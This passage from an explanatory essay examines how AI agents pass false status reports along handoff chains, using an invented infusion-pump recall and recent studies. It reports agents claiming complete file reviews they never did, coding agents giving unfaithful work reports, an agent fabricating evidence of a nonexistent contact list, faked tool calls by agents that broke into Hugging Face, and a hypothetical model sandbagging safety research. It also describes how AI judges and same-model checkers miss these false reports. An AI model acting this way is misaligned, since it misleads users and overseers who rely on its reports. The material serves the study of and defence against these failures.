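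Another objection is that nobody has time to read all this. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long and almost all new. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than six hours. Zvi complains about the length but is grateful that Anthropic disclosed information it did not have to, some of which he finds alarming. A regulator may need the whole report, but the software company in the line 12 example may need only one page listing what has changed since the last version, which faults are open and which safeguards the tests assumed. If the company has to find those facts in the full report, they are effectively buried, which is the first reason Turner gives for people failing to use information they have.

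Frequent notices also bring false alarms. If a developer passed on every complaint about a model, most might prove unfounded, and customers would soon stop reading. But the developer can state in each notice how sure it is, much as a quality flag marks a doubtful meter reading. On 29 August 2025 Anthropic could have written that complaints about Sonnet 4 had risen sharply and that it did not yet know why. Most users would then have had reason to check important answers for a few days, and the utility's controllers could have gone back to reading the switching log instead of the summaries.

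## AI agents that report status to other organisations' agents and staff

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and email. People who receive a status from another organisation's agent usually have no log to check it against, whereas a utility's controllers who doubt an AI summary can check the switching log in their own control room.

According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, companies rarely connect several agents by design. Agents that deal with outsiders mostly have narrow jobs, such as answering customers from a handbook. Most of the evidence on how agents report to one another therefore comes from experiments.

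### A question about 40 pumps

In an invented example, a manufacturer recalls an infusion pump because a fault can make it deliver too much of a drug. A hospital rents 40 of these pumps from a supplier, which has hired a courier to collect them. The head of the hospital's equipment store wants to know whether they are all gone and asks the hospital's agent. That agent asks the supplier's agent, which asks the courier's. The answer comes back like this:

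| Who | What they have to go on | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Courier's driver | 37 pumps in the van; three were not in the store | Scans 37 pumps and closes the job |
| Courier's agent | A closed job | "Collection complete" |
| Supplier's agent | "Collection complete" | "All units withdrawn" |
| Hospital's agent | "All units withdrawn" | "The supplier has confirmed that all 40 recalled pumps are gone" |

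Three pumps are still on the wards. The driver's form had no space for missing pumps, so it left them out from the start. The courier's agent inferred from the closed job that the driver had found every pump. But a closed job, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, does not show the result. The supplier's agent then overstated what it had received, and the hospital's agent added a number that nobody had counted. A read-back at any step would have confirmed the message without revealing the error, because each message is a plausible paraphrase of the one before.

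The supplier's agent could also mislead the hospital with a true answer. In the supplier's database, "withdrawn" might mean only that customers can no longer order the pump. Reid and colleagues warn that even a form with fixed fields does not prevent this, since two organisations can interpret a field called "deadline" or "authorised" differently.

### How the errors add up

Suppose a status passes through ten handoffs, and each one keeps it correct 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the probability that the status arrives correct is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If a check at every handoff catches and corrects four errors in five, the error rate per handoff falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the probability that the status arrives correct rises to 0.996^10, or about 96%.

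One equally good check at the end works as well as the ten checks. It would correct four-fifths of the 18% of statuses that arrive wrong, which again leaves about 96% correct. For the pumps, somebody would walk round the wards and count them. However, a single check at the end doesn't show which handoff failed.

Agents that run on the same model are probably not independent of each other. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would presumably agree even more often.

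Shared errors weaken checking, though they do not necessarily make the chain itself worse. If all ten agents misread exactly the same 2% of messages, 98% would arrive correct. But a checker that runs on the same model may miss the same errors. If it catches only one error in five, the share of messages that arrives correct is 0.984^10, or about 85%, hardly better than with no check. Shared errors can also affect many organisations at once. If every supplier's agent misreads the same recall notice in the same way, every hospital gets the same false reassurance, and comparing answers would not reveal the error.

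### What goes wrong between agents

MAST, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, examined how seven multi-agent systems failed on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators helped sort the failures into 14 types. Repeated rounds of labelling raised their agreement to a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a language model to label runs, after validating its labels. Reid and colleagues report that roughly one in three failures involved coordination between agents.

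That third includes cases where agents withheld information or failed to ask for clarification, which are clearly failed handoffs. It also includes cases where agents strayed from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning, which an agent can do alone. The share due to failed handoffs is therefore probably smaller than a third. The agents in MAST worked for a single client, so the study can't show what happens when agents work for different organisations.

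*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents working for different clients. It recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, sales and security incidents. Each agent had its own isolated computer, its own documents and private instructions from its client, and could reach the other agents only by message.

The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Some agents repeated a calculation, but none fetched the document again. False statuses therefore passed from one agent to the next unopposed:

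- An agent writing an antitrust memo listed an expert's report as "not provided". Another agent had the report, and the first had never asked for it.
- In a contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead agent found no record of an approval in the place where it should have been.
- An agent found its web-browsing tool blocked and told the others it had no internet access. It had not tried a second tool that would have worked.

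Lead agents also often submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. But one agent began its answer by noting that it had only one email and had not seen five other relevant documents. If the courier's agent had done the same, the supplier would have known that "collection complete" was based on a closed job.

AI systems did much of the labelling in this study, and people verified the labels that mattered most. Shekkizhar and colleagues say the study can show which failures occur but not how often. The finding that no agent went back to a source is a stronger claim, and it holds only if the labelling missed no exceptions.

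Reid and colleagues describe a false status that persisted despite correction in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file whose name suggested an export of 93 addresses, rather than replying that there was no such list. Other agents then treated the file as proof. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

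### Work reported as done

Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents report work that they have not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. All the files fitted within the models' limits, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating. They then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen one line found only in that file.

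| What happened in 1,140 runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files and said so | 152 | 13% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 19% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

More than half of all the reports were therefore misleading, including 80% of those on incomplete reviews. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their readers knew that somebody had to look again.

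In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to use subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job) or forbade them to. With subagents, more runs covered every file, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share of misleading reports rose for Anthropic's models and stayed close to 100% for OpenAI's. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which the researchers quote, that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

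These rates should not be applied to agents in general. The researchers used only five jobs and designed them to require thorough reading because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that programming agents had given to real software developers in ordinary use. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or if it went further than the records supported, so some of these claims may have been true.

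The team separately studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent said its change would create the missing tables in a database. It had made the change, but the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user found out only by restarting the program and seeing the same errors. Dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 more messages from the user on average, and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

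The 98% in the calculation above looks high compared with these figures, but a work report contains many claims, and the next agent in a chain may need only one of them.

A second AI system that reads the report may not notice a false claim of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of the databases they were meant to change. On a set of tasks with personal apps, agents that explicitly signalled completion reported success in 76% of their failures. AI judges scored at best 0.54 at detecting these cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success. On another set of tasks, where agents ended with a written message, confident wording misled the judges.

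### When "it didn't work" is the misleading report

An agent can also mislead by reporting failure. Suppose a model does worse work on some kinds of research without saying so. Its developer gives it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completes 10% of the tasks described as safety research and 16% of the others.

A researcher who reads "this approach failed" will assume the approach was at fault, but the cause may be the model that tried it. A single failure is almost no evidence of which. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, 84 of every 100 safety tasks would have failed anyway, so only about six of the 90 failures are due to the model doing worse on safety tasks. Checking the result directly would not help, since the work really is unfinished. The difference shows up only when somebody compares many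 matched tasks. If the model openly refused the safety tasks instead, staff would at least have an accurate status report.

In the pump example, the supplier's agent might report that it "could not locate" three pumps after ending its search early. The hospital would know that pumps were missing, which is safer than false reassurance, but might wrongly conclude that nobody could find them.

### Handover notes written by language models

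Agents also write notes for people who take over unfinished work. The worker going off shift knows things that no computer has recorded, but may forget details that the computer's log keeps, such as exact times. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to combine the worker's knowledge with the log.

Thirteen university students played a game loosely based on a hospital ward. They had ten minutes to fetch items and carry messages for five patients, interrupted by a memory puzzle, and then five minutes to write a handover report. The game's log recorded movements and deliveries but not what the characters said, so the log and the report each contained facts missing from the other.

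The researchers' program turned the raw log and the student's report into short statements such as "Lily is in room 1", matched them, marked contradictions and removed statements that later events had made out of date. A small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then wrote the report. For comparison, the same model also received the original log and student's report with a plain request for a handover report. The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save the next player and how much harm its errors would do. The combined cost in the table is the remaining searching plus three times the harm from errors. Lower is better in both columns.

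| Report (median of 13) | Cost of errors | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 136 | 1,151 |
| Program, using the log only | 0 | 275 |
| Program, using the log and the student's report | 46 | 370 |
| Plain request, using the log and the student's report | 180 | 773 |

With the same two sources, the program's error score was a quarter of the plain request's. Adding the student's report to the log saved the next player significantly more searching, but it also introduced mistakes that the log could not correct. On the combined measure, the program did better without the report. That ranking depends on the researchers' choice to count a false statement as three times as bad as a missing one, so an organisation would have to decide what weighting suits its own work.

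The program lost its advantage when a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, wrote the reports. The plain request had a combined score of 203 and the program 233, where lower is better. A program like this still produces a list of contradictions that a person can inspect, which may be useful with any model. No second player took over a game, so the study measured the reports but not what a receiver did with them. About a third of what the students wrote was advice, such as dealing with one patient at a time. The program largely set this advice aside, and the scoring gave no credit for it.

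Bishop and colleagues also summarise three studies of real hospital notes. Hartman and colleagues compared emergency handoff notes written by a language model with notes written by doctors. They found the model's notes potentially useful, but in need of careful safety evaluation before hospitals relied on them. In a study by Genes and colleagues, emergency staff reviewed AI summaries and found omissions and misleading descriptions. Chen and colleagues reported that nurses at several hospitals saved time with AI-drafted handover notes. The instructions were tightly limited, and a nurse had to verify every note.

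As summarised, the results cover the quality of the notes and the time saved, whereas the I-PASS trial measured harm to patients. The rule that nurses must verify each note also depends on their attention at the end of a shift. Reid and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers by inserting known errors into the material they approve. A hospital could do this with notes for invented patients before relying on the rule.

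### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reid and colleagues regard fixed message formats as one of the most valuable controls. An agent fills in set fields instead of writing a sentence, and an empty field makes the receiving agent stop and ask. For the pumps, the fields could be "number rented", "number collected" and "serial numbers not found". The courier's agent could not have filled in the last field just from seeing that the job was closed. It would have had to ask the driver.

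The framework mainly proposes this remedy and does not test it. In the handover game, structure reduced errors with the weaker model, which partly supports the remedy. One run by Shekkizhar and colleagues shows a limit of the remedy. An agent investigating a break-in worked out which machine the intruder had used and objected when another agent isolated a different one. The first agent's final record named the intruder's machine in the text but the other machine in the field for the isolated machine. That entry was arguably true, since the other agent said it had isolated that machine, but a program that read only the field would have treated the threat as over.

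Attaching evidence to each claim has been better tested. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares every claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The researchers also labelled the reports themselves, so an outside test might produce a lower score.

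The detector needs the full work record, which a supplier may not want to show a customer. Reid and colleagues propose cryptographic certificates that prove one fact without revealing the rest, for example that a buyer has enough money but not how much. For the pumps, the supplier could simply send the courier's list of scanned serial numbers, and the hospital's agent would count 37.

Evidence for a status report should come from the system that recorded it, not from the agent's account. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

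Checking the result directly avoids relying on a chain of reports. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, checks took place only where the rules of the exchange required them, for example when a program compared two sets of numbers and blocked the work because they differed. Advani exposed false reports of success by checking the database itself. These studies show that direct checks can reveal errors, but they did not compare organisations' agents with and without such checks to measure how many errors they prevent. A database is also easier to check than a hospital ward, where somebody has to go and look.

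A contradiction is useful only if somebody acts on it. In one scenario, a buyer's agent asked for a refund because a parcel had gone to the wrong address. The seller's agent claimed that the postcode matched the order, although its own record showed a different one. The agent handling the payment noticed that the two sides had given different tracking numbers, but it accepted the claim about the postcode and held the money instead of refunding it. As with FirstEnergy and AEP in 2003, two sources disagreed and nobody checked the equipment or record that could have shown which was right.

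Naming a person to call is the least tested of these remedies. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a named, accountable owner, but they cite no trial in which this reduced errors. The owner may not be able to answer a question about three pumps at seven in the evening, and San Francisco's dispatchers found that a contact number is little use when nobody picks up. The hospital needs the number of someone at the courier who can reach the driver, and its agent needs an instruction to pass that number on whenever the count is not 40.
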